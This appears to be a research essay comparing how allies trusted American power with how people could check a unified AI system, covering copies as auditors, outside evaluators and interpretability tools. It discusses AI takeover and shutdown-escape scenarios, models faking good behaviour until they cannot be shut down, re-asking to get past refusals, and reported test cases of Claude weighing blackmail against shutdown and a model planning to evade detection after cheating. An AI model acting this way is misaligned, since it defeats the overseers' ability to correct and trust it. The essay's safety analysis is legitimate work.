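Glaser finds the other half of Ikenberry's theory far more convincing than the argument about binding. He accepts that American democracy gave the allies information about American intentions, which made them much less worried that the United States would exploit them. He uses similar reasoning to explain why the European Union did not arm against the United States after the Cold War. But he thinks the effect was probably small compared with the effects of the Soviet threat and American power. American intentions also looked benign, he notes, because the United States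 had historically been reluctant to involve itself in European security, which could have been true of a closed state too.

### Reassuring to whom?

Chinese and German officials could read the same American newspapers, but they drew different conclusions. German military spending fell in the late 1990s, while China's rose from about $14 billion to $23 billion. John Owen thinks the difference lies in what each country's leaders wanted for their own society. Leaders have much less reason to fear a power that shares their political aims than one that would like to see them replaced.

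Owen's Italian example compares groups within one country that faced the same foreign powers. After Mussolini fell in 1943, Italian liberals and Christian Democrats welcomed American influence and feared the Soviet Union, while communists and socialists felt the opposite and did not want American aid. Russia in the 1990s is a less clear case. It was friendliest to the United States while liberals were advising Boris Yeltsin and grew cooler as they lost influence, but by then NATO was also expanding towards its borders.

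On this view, openness can make a hegemon more frightening. China's leaders could see that many Americans wanted China to become a democracy, which would have ended the Communist Party's monopoly on power. More transparency in Washington would only have confirmed that Americans wanted this.

Michael Tomz and Jessica Weeks's *Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace* (2013) gives some support to both Owen and Ikenberry. In an experiment, they told British and American respondents about a country that was developing nuclear weapons and varied whether it was a democracy. Support for a military strike was more than ten percentage points lower when the country was a democracy, largely because respondents found it less threatening. Since the rest of the description was the same, this is rare evidence that the type of government itself affects fear. But the word "democracy" may have made respondents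 think of shared values as much as of a free press or a divided government, and all of them lived in democracies.

Some of America's Cold War relationships fit Owen's theory badly. India was a democracy but leaned towards the Soviet Union because it feared China. South Korea and Taiwan were dictatorships for most of the Cold War but stayed close to the United States. Owen explains such cases by saying that an outside danger can override ideology, and that two governments may share an ideological enemy and little else. Both points are sensible, but they make his explanation harder to distinguish from the simpler one that countries align against threats. He also notes that the United States treats liberal countries better than others, so Germans may have trusted Washington because it treated Germany well.

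Ikenberry can accept much of this, since he wrote in 2001 that inequalities of power are less threatening between democracies. That concession narrows his claim, because American openness would then reassure mainly those who already approve of what it reveals.

### Moscow's allies and Asia's

The Soviet Union had a closed political system, and its alliance fared very differently. In November 1956 Hungary announced that it was leaving the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led military alliance, and Soviet troops crushed its government within days. When Charles de Gaulle took France out of NATO's military command in 1966 and told the Americans to remove their troops, they were gone by the following spring. In 1989 Moscow stopped using force to keep its allies, and the Pact fell apart within two years. Every former member except the Soviet Union is now part of NATO, either directly or, like East Germany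 and Czechoslovakia, through a successor.

Ikenberry quotes the historian John Lewis Gaddis, who thinks American statesmen negotiated and compromised with allies because they were used to doing so at home. The contrast between 1956 and 1966 fits that view. But the Soviet Union differed from the United States in much more than secrecy. It had imposed communist governments that few East Europeans had chosen, and those governments might have fallen without it. The Soviet allies' rush to leave could have been a reaction to coercion, and they might have been just as eager to leave if the Soviet Union had had a free press.

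Adjusting for coercion is difficult because coercion may be partly a result of secrecy. A closed leader that cannot reassure its allies may have to coerce them, and adjusting for coercion would then hide some of the effect of openness. But if Moscow coerced its allies for other reasons, the comparison would exaggerate that effect without the adjustment.

China is a better comparison than Eastern Europe because the Soviet Union never occupied it. China was a willing ally in 1950 and a bitter enemy by the late 1960s. Owen attributes the split partly to doctrine, though it looks like distrust of a closed alliance leader. Chinese leaders thought Nikita Khrushchev had betrayed communism by repudiating Stalin. They also needed Soviet help less once their rule was secure.

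America's Asian allies dealt with the same Congress and press as its European allies but shared fewer institutions with the United States. West Germany belonged to both NATO and the European Community. Japan had only its treaty with the United States, which Ikenberry described in 2001 as the one serious institution through which it could signal restraint and commitment. If many shared institutions were essential, Japan should have hedged more than West Germany did. Instead, it spent only about 1 percent of its economy on defence and stayed as close to Washington as West Germany did. Because American openness was the same for both countries, the comparison provides little evidence about the effect of openness, but it does suggest that allies can do without most of the institutions.

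South Korea did hedge. Nixon announced in 1969 that Asian allies would have to do more for their own defence, and in 1971 he withdrew one of the two American divisions in the country, about 20,000 troops. President Park Chung-hee then started a secret nuclear weapons programme, which he gave up a few years later under American pressure. Seoul understood American policy well, and it hedged because it saw that the United States wanted to do less in Asia.

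### Watching the decision on Iraq

Allies had an unusually good view of American policymaking in the months before the invasion of Iraq in March 2003. President George W. Bush argued for war in public, Congress voted on it, and officials leaked their disagreements to newspapers. In February Colin Powell, the secretary of state, presented the case to the United Nations Security Council. France made clear it would veto a resolution authorising force. The United States and Britain dropped their draft resolution and invaded anyway.

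The opponents saw the decision coming but could not stop it. An open government can also reveal what its leaders intend while misleading everyone about their reasons. Powell's evidence of chemical and biological weapons turned out to be wrong, and neither Congress nor most of the press had exposed its weakness in time.

Allies had more effect where they controlled something the United States needed. On 1 March Turkey's parliament fell three votes short of letting American troops invade Iraq from its territory, and the Americans had to drop their plan for a northern front. Lobbying in Washington had not achieved this, and France and Germany controlled nothing comparable that the United States needed.

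If openness alone had kept allies from balancing against the United States, its failure to stop Washington from invading Iraq in 2003 should have had large consequences. That April the leaders of France, Germany, Belgium and Luxembourg proposed a military planning headquarters separate from NATO's, but little came of it, and none of the four left the alliance. Britain, Spain, Poland and several other allies had supported the war. Probably none of these allies thought the United States might invade them next. The war showed that allies could not restrain American power in general, but because Iraq was an enemy of the United States, it did not show that American power endangered them.

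Ikenberry's later essay *Reflections on After Victory* considers how well his theory holds up after the Iraq war, the rise of China and the Trump administration's "radical assault" on the postwar order. The Trump case bears most directly on the idea that trust depends on domestic checks, because the challenge came from an American president.

### What allied opinion can show

Opinion of the United States fell sharply in 2025. The Pew Research Center surveyed 24 other countries that spring and found that views of the United States had worsened in 15 of them since the year before. In the median country, half of respondents thought American democracy was working well, and nearly as many thought it was not. In the same survey, 59 percent of Canadians named the United States as the greatest threat to their country, 55 percent named it as their most important ally, and many must have named it as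 both. In a November 2025 poll for the European Council on Foreign Relations, reported by Timothy Garton Ash, Ivan Krastev and Mark Leonard in January 2026, only 16 percent of EU citizens considered the United States an ally, and 20 percent saw it as a rival or enemy.

These results fit the expectation that trust falls when checks weaken. But Donald Trump had also put tariffs on allies, talked of making Canada the fifty-first state and refused to rule out using force to take Greenland from Denmark. Any of these would have alarmed people, whether or not they had thought about the separation of powers.

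Older surveys help a little, because Pew has asked Germans the same question for more than twenty years. The table shows the share of Germans with a favourable view of the United States just before and after each recent change of president.

| Change of president | Year before | Year after |
|---|---|---|
| Bush to Obama | 31% (2008) | 64% (2009) |
| Obama to Trump | 57% (2016) | 35% (2017) |
| Trump to Biden | 26% (2020) | 59% (2021) |
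| Biden to Trump | 49% (2024) | 33% (2025) |

The American constitution stayed the same and the press stayed free throughout these years. German opinion still moved by 16 to 33 points within about a year, as one would expect from each president's popularity in Europe. Evidently Germans were judging the president and his policies far more than the system of government. The swings also suggest that they did not expect Congress and the courts to keep a president's policies steady.

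The table can also be read more favourably to openness. Elections make a bad president temporary, so an ally that dislikes one can wait for the next. That might explain why Germany stayed in the alliance in 2020, when only a quarter of Germans thought well of the United States. But Germany also had no other protector, so the evidence can't confirm this. A favourable opinion also isn't the same as trust, since a person can dislike the United States and still expect it to defend Germany. And governments decide whether to hedge, and they know things that the public does not.

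Governments' actions are therefore better evidence, but they are also ambiguous. On the night he won Germany's election in February 2025, Friedrich Merz said that Europe should become independent of the United States step by step. That June, the NATO allies agreed to raise spending on defence and related needs to 5 percent of their economies by 2035. The increase looks like hedging against an unreliable protector, but Trump had also demanded it, and Russia's war in Ukraine would have been reason enough to spend more under any American president.

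### One hegemon with everything at once

The United States has an open government, an ocean between it and its main allies, a rich market and political values that most West European leaders share. A hegemon could have any of sixteen combinations of these four traits, but the United States had all of them and the Soviet Union, as most East Europeans saw it, had none. Comparing the two shows that having all four reassures allies better than having none, but any one of the four could account for most of the difference.

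Researchers can usually learn more about a cause when it changes while the others stay the same. America's distance from its allies never changes. The Soviet threat disappeared, but American power grew relative to everyone else's at the same time, so allies could have been calm in the 1990s either because they trusted America or because they were resigned to its power. In 2025 the checks on the president weakened while his policies towards allies became harsher. These changes were connected, because a president who wants to press allies hard has reason to sideline anyone who might stop him, and he can press them harder once he has.

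A survey experiment could separate the two more cleanly. Researchers could show respondents in allied countries one of two versions of a story about an American threat to an ally, varying only whether Congress or the courts could block it. If respondents trusted the United States equally in both versions, divided government would matter less to them than Ikenberry supposes. But the experiment would measure public opinion at one moment, while Ikenberry's claim is about what governments learned over decades.

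## Does a single AI system have any internal checks?

Openness, vetoes and access depended on people whose interests differed from the president's, such as senators who wanted to be re-elected and reporters who wanted a story. An AI system could run much of a country without any such people inside it.

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that developers set by training. A company can run the same weights on thousands of computers at once, so one copy might answer a customer while another writes software. In a unified AI system, one model or copies of it make every decision, and no separate part can refuse. The system may look like a large organisation from outside, with one copy acting as manager and others as accountants and auditors.

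Suppose a unified AI system runs a country's ports, power stations and tax office, and has promised to hand back any of them when parliament asks. Parliament faces the same commitment problem as America's allies. The system may hand back a port while parliament can still switch the system off, but refuse once parliament no longer can. The table compares the system with the United States.

| Source of restraint | United States | Unified AI system | Nearest outside substitute today |
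|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals who gain by exposing a bad plan | Opposition party | None | Competing AI companies |
| Independent reporting | Press | None, only records of its own activity | Journalists, outside evaluators |
| Consent needed to act | Congress, courts | None | Company managers, regulators |
| A hearing for outsiders | Embassies, lobbyists | Conversation with a copy | Public consultation on the model's rules |
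| Power of removal | Elections, impeachment | None | Shutdown or retraining by the developer |
| People who carry out orders | Soldiers, officials | Copies | Company staff |

The system's records could be far more complete than the minutes of any cabinet meeting, because computers can store every word each copy writes. But governments also face newspapers and opposition parties that look for problems because they benefit from finding them. Somebody outside the system would need a similar motive to read its records, and enough skill to understand them.

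Access to an AI model also gives a citizen less influence than access to American officials gave an ally. When Macmillan won over an official in Washington, that official could argue Britain's case in meetings that Macmillan did not attend. Millions of people can talk to an AI model, whereas few foreigners ever met an American president, but a citizen who wins over one copy of the model usually changes only that conversation.

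The last row of the table may matter most. Fisher (2025), in *Liberty by Design*, lists ways that ordinary staff restrain the institutions they work for. They refuse orders, resign or talk to the press, and a conspiracy becomes harder to maintain as more people join it. One of Fisher's examples is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 treated a warning of American missiles as a false alarm. Fisher worries mainly about human leaders who have obedient machines in place of staff, but the staff would also be missing if the AI itself were the danger. Allies could take some comfort because turning NATO against them would have needed thousands of people, some of whom would have talked. If copies of one model did the work, a plan of that size could be kept as secret as the preparations for Nixon's trip to China.

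### Why ten copies are not ten senators

Copies of a model differ in some ways. They receive different instructions and see different documents, and chance affects what each one writes. One copy can often find mistakes in another's work.

A senator, though, answers to voters at home and holds a seat that the president can't take away. A copy that audits the others does so only because it was instructed to, and if the system writes its own instructions, it can end the audit. The copies also share the same training, so if that training produced a tendency to hold on to the ports, the auditor has it too.

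Statistics offers a way to see which failures extra copies can catch. The average squared error of a series of attempts has two parts: squared bias, which comes from being wrong in the same direction every time, and variance, which comes from differences between attempts. Averaging n independent attempts leaves the bias alone and divides the variance by n:

error = bias² + variance / n.

Suppose a single attempt has an error of 1. If variance accounts for 0.8 of it, ten copies reduce the error to 0.2 + 0.08 = 0.28. If variance accounts for only 0.2, they reduce it to 0.8 + 0.02 = 0.82. So extra copies help a lot against careless mistakes but very little against an aim they all share.

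Senators can share a bad aim too, but voters can replace them with people who don't. Copies of an AI might diverge if each kept its own memories for years and answered to different people. The system would then be less unified and might work more like the multi-part designs some researchers propose.

### Inconsistency is not a veto

AI models can contradict themselves, which can look like a kind of internal disagreement. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), by Hägele and colleagues, measured this inconsistency using the same split between bias and variance, defining a model's incoherence as the share of its error that comes from variance. In the tasks and models they tested, failures became more incoherent the longer a model spent reasoning and acting. Larger models were more incoherent than smaller ones in several experiments, though not in all. The researchers therefore expect some future failures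 to resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

Inconsistency in an AI system might reassure parliament a little, because taking over a country requires a long series of consistent steps. It is less reassuring about whether the system will keep its promises, since keeping one for twenty years also takes consistency.

Incoherence isn't a check either. Suppose a copy randomly refuses a harmful task nine times out of ten. Anyone who can ask again, including another copy, has a 65 percent chance of at least one acceptance in ten tries and a 90 percent chance in 22. By contrast, when the Senate rejected Mike Mansfield's plan to halve the American force in Europe, he couldn't get around the vote by asking a different senator. A refusal works as a veto only if it binds everyone else, and in a unified system one copy's refusal doesn't bind the others.

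### Who can restrain an AI from outside?

Many people can constrain today's AI systems. Staff at the companies that own them can retrain them or switch them off. Those companies have competitors, investors and customers, and courts can make them pay for harm. Since August 2025 the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess serious risks and report serious incidents. The ability to switch a system off makes these checks stronger, in one respect, than any that America's allies had over the United States.

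Some companies also publish a model specification, which describes how they want a model to behave. Outsiders can compare the model's conduct with the specification and complain when they differ. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), a paper on how the United States could reassure its rivals about powerful AI, suggests writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into these specifications. The government could then set a public process for changing the specifications, monitor any removal of a guarantee and limit who can use a model without it. The paper also warns that training sometimes fails to make a model follow its specification.

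The public can also help write the rules. In 2023 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked roughly 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on them. Anthropic then trained a model on the resulting rules. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, cites research of this kind as evidence that rules from public deliberation can guide a model as effectively as rules from experts. Such deliberation gives people something like Ikenberry's voice opportunities, but the participants could not make Anthropic use their rules in its products.

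### What METR could see at Anthropic

In autumn 2026 METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests advanced models, got an unusually close look at Anthropic to estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's work on new AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), an unsigned blog post, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and took no payment. Anthropic showed them data on training, computing power and the test scores of unreleased models.

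METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to help from AI. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the tests, and that METR did not have unrestricted access to the company's systems or unreleased models.

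According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could also remove any information that was not already public from what METR published. METR kept the right to say when this had happened and whether its findings depended on the missing material. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it "could accelerate other AI developers".

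Readers therefore have METR's conclusions but can't check the best evidence for them. They have to trust METR, which has less reason than Anthropic to mislead them. This is better than trusting Anthropic alone, but it provides much less openness than Deudney and Ikenberry described.

Even this limited access revealed things the public could not have learned otherwise. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of a risk report Anthropic wrote in August. The public version described the speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate of just under two, which the company thought more likely too high than too low, though it considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

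In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low. METR also found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its own early-warning threshold.

METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic in May, judging that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a survey cited in the report had a small sample and coarse questions.

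METR could disagree in public, much as an opposition party does, but it could not veto what Anthropic trained or released. Congress has stronger powers, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, backs the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that it subpoena Anthropic, which might reveal evidence that METR could not publish.

Some of this access is becoming more regular. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive access like employees have. The company says that evaluators should own no shares in it and should not depend on it for money or operations. Several AI companies have also pledged, in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, to work with independent auditors or evaluators. But access is worth less when the stronger party decides whom to include and when, as France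 discovered over the Australian submarines.

According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic gave METR free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyse data. If evaluators come to rely on the model they are judging, its faults could also distort the evaluation, which would be more worrying with a less trustworthy AI. METR was assessing a company's pace of research, so its work also doesn't show whether a model would keep a promise.

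### If the AI no longer needed anyone

William III put up with Parliament partly because he needed its taxes, and the United States could not invade Iraq from Turkey without Turkish consent. AI systems today similarly depend on people for electricity, computer chips, repairs and legal permission to operate.

*The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) considers what happens to human institutions when this kind of need disappears. Throughout history the owners of capital have depended on workers, and democratic institutions rest partly on that dependence. If machines did the work and the fighting, elites would have less reason to preserve those institutions. Carvalho considers this outcome unlikely but catastrophic, and focuses on human elites rather than an AI that acts for itself. The argument applies even more directly to such an AI, which might need neither workers nor owners.

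Suppose the system in the example learned to make its own chips and could defend its factories and power stations. Company staff could then no longer switch it off. A court could still fine the company, but the company could not change what the system did. If the system still let evaluators in, they might publish an alarming report, but nobody could act on it.

The model might keep following its specification if training had worked well enough. Parliament would then be relying on the system's aims, as an ally would rely on a king's good character. That could turn out well, but it would not be a check, because nobody could do anything if the aims were wrong. Other AI systems of similar strength might still restrain it, which is one reason people are interested in designs with several parts.

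### Promises made before the power arrives

Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use a decisive AI advantage to threaten their survival. They are writing about a state that has an AI, so we extend their argument if we apply it to the AI itself.

They describe two obstacles. The power-shift problem is that a state's conduct today is weak evidence of what it would do with overwhelming strength, since penalties that seem large today may seem trivial then. The type-shift problem is that a state's aims can change, either because new people take office or because power changes the people already there.

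In their model, a state is either restrained or aggressive, and its rival does not know which. The state sends a signal of restraint, and the rival decides whether to attack while it still can. If the rival holds off, the state gains its advantage and chooses whether to exploit it. A signal that only uses up resources tells the rival nothing, because an aggressive state has even more reason than a restrained one to pay for being left alone. A penalty that falls only on exploitation can work, but it has to be at least as large as the gain:

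m ≥ V,

where m is the penalty and V is what an aggressive state would gain. With a large enough penalty both kinds of state hold back, so the rival doesn't need to know which it faces. The trouble is that V could be enormous. Audience costs would probably be too small to match it, especially since a state that dominates everyone may care little about its reputation abroad.

A model might behave well in tests only so that people leave it alone. If it were capable of planning to keep power it had been given, it would also be capable of giving that power back on request until people could no longer shut it down. Years of obedience would then look the same whether or not the model was trustworthy. This worry is weaker for an incoherent model, which might reveal its intentions by acting inconsistently.

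For type shift, Patell and Guest derive a limit on how much risk the rival will accept. Let p be the probability that a restrained state turns aggressive, c the cost to the rival of attacking early, and L its loss if the state exploits it. The rival holds off only if

p ≤ c / L.

Suppose a rival loses 10 if it hedges by attacking, 1,000 if it trusts the other side and is exploited, and nothing if it trusts and the other side shows restraint. The rival will then trust only if it thinks restraint is at least 99 percent likely, so it will accept no more than a 1 percent chance that the other side abandons restraint. This is another form of the trust threshold.

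An AI might do better than a state on this point, because elections keep replacing a state's leaders, whereas a company can store a model's weights unchanged for as long as it likes. But the same weights can produce different behaviour in a situation unlike anything in training, and having overwhelming power would be such a situation. A guarantee about one model also gives little assurance if that model helps to build a successor without the guarantee, and METR's findings suggest that AI already does a good deal of the work of building new models.

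Patell and Guest consider requiring each system to refuse to help build a successor that lacks the guarantee. They think this would be extremely hard and also dangerous, because people may need to change an AI's goals to prevent accidents, and bad rules could become permanent along with good ones. In Ikenberry's theory, weaker states have less to fear when a state binds itself. By contrast, an AI bound to its present aims might keep its promises better but would be harder for people to correct if those aims were wrong.

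Another of their proposals would deliberately preserve some dependence. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a foreign country and use them remotely, so the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its word. For an AI, the equivalent would be to leave its power supply with people who could cut it off. Patell and Guest point out that a powerful enough state might take its chips back by force, and a powerful enough AI might do the same with its power supply.

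### When one failure weakens every check

Rost imagines a single superintelligent system in a position of authority. It is far more capable than any human institution and has a limited legal mandate that it at least tries to fulfil. Its authority must meet six requirements: it must be legitimate, accountable, open to correction, open to challenge by the people it governs, confined to its mandate, and arranged so that its failure would not cause everything else to fail.

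Rost finds that the system would fail on four of the six however people built it. Better institutions might keep the system within its mandate and limit the damage if it failed. Legitimacy and the ability to challenge the system are harder, because both depend on people being able to follow the reasoning of whoever governs them. Rost thinks these two require new political theory. Accountability and correction depend more on technical progress.

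The paper's comparison with central banks is its most useful part for judging an AI's promises. A central bank can be secretive about its reasoning and still have to answer questions from legislators, who can influence who runs it. A weakness in one check need not weaken the others, because legislators can judge the bank's performance themselves. If legislators could not judge a superintelligent system's performance, they would learn less from its explanations, ask worse questions and not know when to punish it. Rost therefore expects checks that are separate in human institutions to fail together in such a system.

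A small example shows how much this could matter. Suppose that three independent checks each catch 80 percent of abuses when overseers understand what the system is doing. An abuse then escapes all three only 0.8 percent of the time. Now suppose there is a 30 percent chance that the overseers don't understand it, in which case no check works. The chance that an abuse escapes becomes

0.3 + 0.7 × 0.008 ≈ 0.31.

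As with correlated vetoes, a fourth check would barely lower this, whereas better understanding would lower it a great deal.

One objection is that the paper assumes its conclusion, since it supposes an AI that people can't understand and then finds that they can't hold it to account. Rost replies that the same six requirements give mixed results for existing institutions, so they aren't designed to produce failure. That answers only part of the objection, because the failures still depend on how large the gap in ability is between people and the AI.

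People can also judge some results without following the reasoning behind them. Parliament can see whether the system has handed back a port without understanding how the system runs it. Rost accepts that people can judge an authority by its record when the gap in ability is moderate. But if that record dates from before the system became dominant, the power-shift problem makes it unreliable evidence.

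### An AI that expects to keep growing

In Ikenberry's account, a leading state restrains itself mainly because it expects to weaken. A dominant AI might instead expect to grow stronger. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop AI research from accelerating further over the next year. A system that expected its lead to keep growing would have little use for rules that would protect it after it weakened. It could still save effort by cooperating with people instead of coercing them, but it would save less if coercion became easy.

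If the lead were temporary, people would also need less reassurance. Patell and Guest note that a rival who expects to catch up only has to trust the leader until then. The same would apply to an AI whose competitors were a few months behind.

Individual models face decline because developers regularly replace them with better ones. A model that cared about what happened afterwards might accept limits now in return for some influence over its successor. Or it might act while it still could, as a state that expects to fall behind may prefer to fight early. In 1945 the United States could expect decades of gradual relative decline, during which it would keep benefiting from the rules it had written. A model that its developer plans to retire soon has much less time to benefit from a bargain.

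## Can interpretability let outsiders verify what an AI intends?

Parliament would have less need to guess at the system's plans for the ports if it could find those plans inside the system. Diplomats could study an American president's speeches and budget but not the contents of his head, whereas an AI's developer can copy out every number in the model. Interpretability methods are ways of finding out what a neural network represents and computes by examining its internals. If these methods were good enough, they might make up for a unified AI system's lack of newspapers and opposition parties.

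### Programs that can read each other

Game theorists have used the Prisoner's Dilemma to work out what perfect reading could achieve. Two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, but if only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Each player gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect and get 1. Promising beforehand to cooperate changes nothing, because neither player has a reason to keep the promise.

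Now suppose each player sends a computer program to play, and each program can read the other's code before it moves. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz called a pair of programs a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by sending a different one. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) includes a simple example, IsMeBot, which cooperates only with a program whose code is identical to its own. Two copies of IsMeBot get 2 each, and a player who sends anything else against it gets at most 1, because IsMeBot defects. But adding even an irrelevant comment to one copy's code will make the other copy defect.

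Barasz and colleagues proposed a sturdier program, FairBot, in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014). FairBot reads the opponent's code and looks for a mathematical proof that the opponent will cooperate with it. If it finds one, it cooperates; otherwise it defects. A program that always defects can't exploit FairBot, because FairBot will never find a proof that such a program cooperates, as long as the logic it uses proves only true statements.

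When FairBot meets another FairBot, each seems to be waiting for the other. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) goes through the reasons why they cooperate anyway. Let P be the statement that FairBot cooperates with FairBot, and let □P mean that P is provable. If FairBot finds a proof of P, its code makes it cooperate, and then P is true. Anyone can confirm this from the code, so the logical system can prove

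□P → P.

By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P. Here P is the statement that both FairBots cooperate, so both find a proof of it and cooperate. Comments in the code no longer matter, because FairBot checks what its opponent will do, not how its code looks.

FairBot solves the commitment problem without a court or a reputation, because the other program can read its code to see what it will do. This works only if each program can analyze the code it reads, if that code is what will actually run, and if each program can still defect based on what it reads. Parliament might have none of these advantages when dealing with a powerful AI.

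### Why weights are harder to read than code

Developers write a training program that sets a neural network's billions of weights through small adjustments, so no line of code specifies how the network will behave. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* (2023) explains that researchers know the mathematics of a trained network exactly, because each neuron does simple arithmetic, but don't know why that arithmetic produces the behaviour they see. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) quotes an older comparison between interpreting a network and recovering readable source code from a compiled program. The comparison may be too hopeful, because a compiled program, unlike a trained network, began as readable source code.

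FairBot also needs a proof. Proving that a model will always return a port on request means proving it for every message the model might receive. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about 10^470 possible 100-word messages, so inspectors can't try them all, and nobody knows how to prove such a claim about a large language model.

IsMeBot's method does carry over, because two people can easily check that they hold exactly the same weights. The check identifies the model but doesn't show how it will behave.

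### Reading a model's activations

When a model processes text, it produces long lists of intermediate numbers called activations. Researchers have several tools for turning these into something a person can understand.

| Tool | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | A simple classifier learns from labelled activations to recognise one thing, such as harmful text | Researchers need examples of what they are looking for |
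| Sparse autoencoder | A second network breaks an activation into a few "features" from a large learned set | It can miss things, and somebody has to work out what each feature means |
| Logit lens | Researchers convert a half-finished calculation into the words it currently favours | It gives only single words |
| Activation oracle | A retrained copy of the model answers questions about activations | It learns only from questions whose answers researchers already know |
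| Natural language autoencoder | One copy of the model describes an activation in English, and another rebuilds the activation from the description | It can invent details |

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses "reader" for any method that turns activations into text, which covers the last three. The newest is the easiest for a layman to use. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues built it at Anthropic and described it in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). They trained the describing copy and the rebuilding copy together to make the rebuilt activation as close as possible to the original. The finished versions recovered 60 to 80 percent of the variation in the activations.

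That score doesn't measure whether a description is true, so the researchers checked some descriptions in other ways. When Claude Opus 4.6 completed a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the description suggested that the model had already chosen "rabbit" as the rhyme. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, turned the edited text back into an activation and used it to adjust the model. This changed the rhyme as intended about half of the time. The descriptions evidently capture some, but not all, of what the model uses.

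The same descriptions quoted phrases that did not appear in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for recurring themes and confirm them by other means. An inspector can check a quotation against the text, but has no original against which to check a description of the model's plans. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) also objects that a description may correctly identify an internal state without explaining it.

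Another common worry is that these tools only paraphrase the text the model is processing. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test on twelve models that others had trained to hint at a secret word, such as "moon", without ever saying it. Paraphrasing the text would not have revealed the word, but the descriptions named it at 14 to 27 percent of the positions examined.

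Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, which anyone can read without special tools, but a model can leave things out of that reasoning. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude learned that an engineer planned to shut it down and found information it could use to blackmail him. In some runs Claude behaved well and wrote nothing about being in a test, yet the description of its activations included "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), descriptions also showed a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, considering how to avoid detection after it cheated on a training task.

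An AI's written reasoning is therefore a little like the public debate in Washington, while its activations are closer to Kennan's secret memorandum. In 1948, an ally would have valued even a rough and partly wrong translation of that memorandum.

### Are single neurons readable after all?

Sparse autoencoders became popular because individual neurons seemed impossible to interpret. One well-known neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons uses the same neurons to represent unrelated concepts. If so, researchers would have to separate the concepts before they could study the network.

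In October 2026, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argued that the field had misread this evidence. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. By this count, roughly 90 percent of the units in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job, another 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. In 2023, a project Cammarata had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7 percent of neurons, even by its most generous measure. The paper attributes much of the apparent muddle to neurons that come to respond to related ideas during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which contains neither sequence. Cammarata calls all this a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what counts as one job.

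Two studies published in November support much of it. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations in another Qwen model, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9 percent. A second model, given a written description of a neuron, could predict with 95 percent accuracy whether a passage would activate that neuron, though the comparison was with random text, which makes the task easier. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) at Anthropic found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts to a model's output at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. Facts are usually spread over many neurons, but those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. Earlier in the year, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model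 Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that explanations built from neurons need about as few components as those built from autoencoder features.

Critics mostly dispute how far this goes. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested 23 open models and found that larger ones need more neurons for each word, though a smaller share of their total. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many as the smallest. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, accepts that neurons may be clean but expects overlap in the running total that each layer of the network adds to, and many reading tools work on that total. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, found a single direction in activation space that steered a model towards four different tasks depending only on how strongly it was applied,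 which is a problem for tools that treat a direction as a concept.

If individual neurons were readable, inspectors could avoid the errors of a second network trained to interpret the first, but they would still be far from knowing what the AI intends. An ally who knew the job of every clerk in the State Department would not know from that alone whether the department meant to break a treaty. Inspectors would still have to work out how thousands of neurons act together, in a situation that may not have arisen yet.

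### Looking for something that somebody hid

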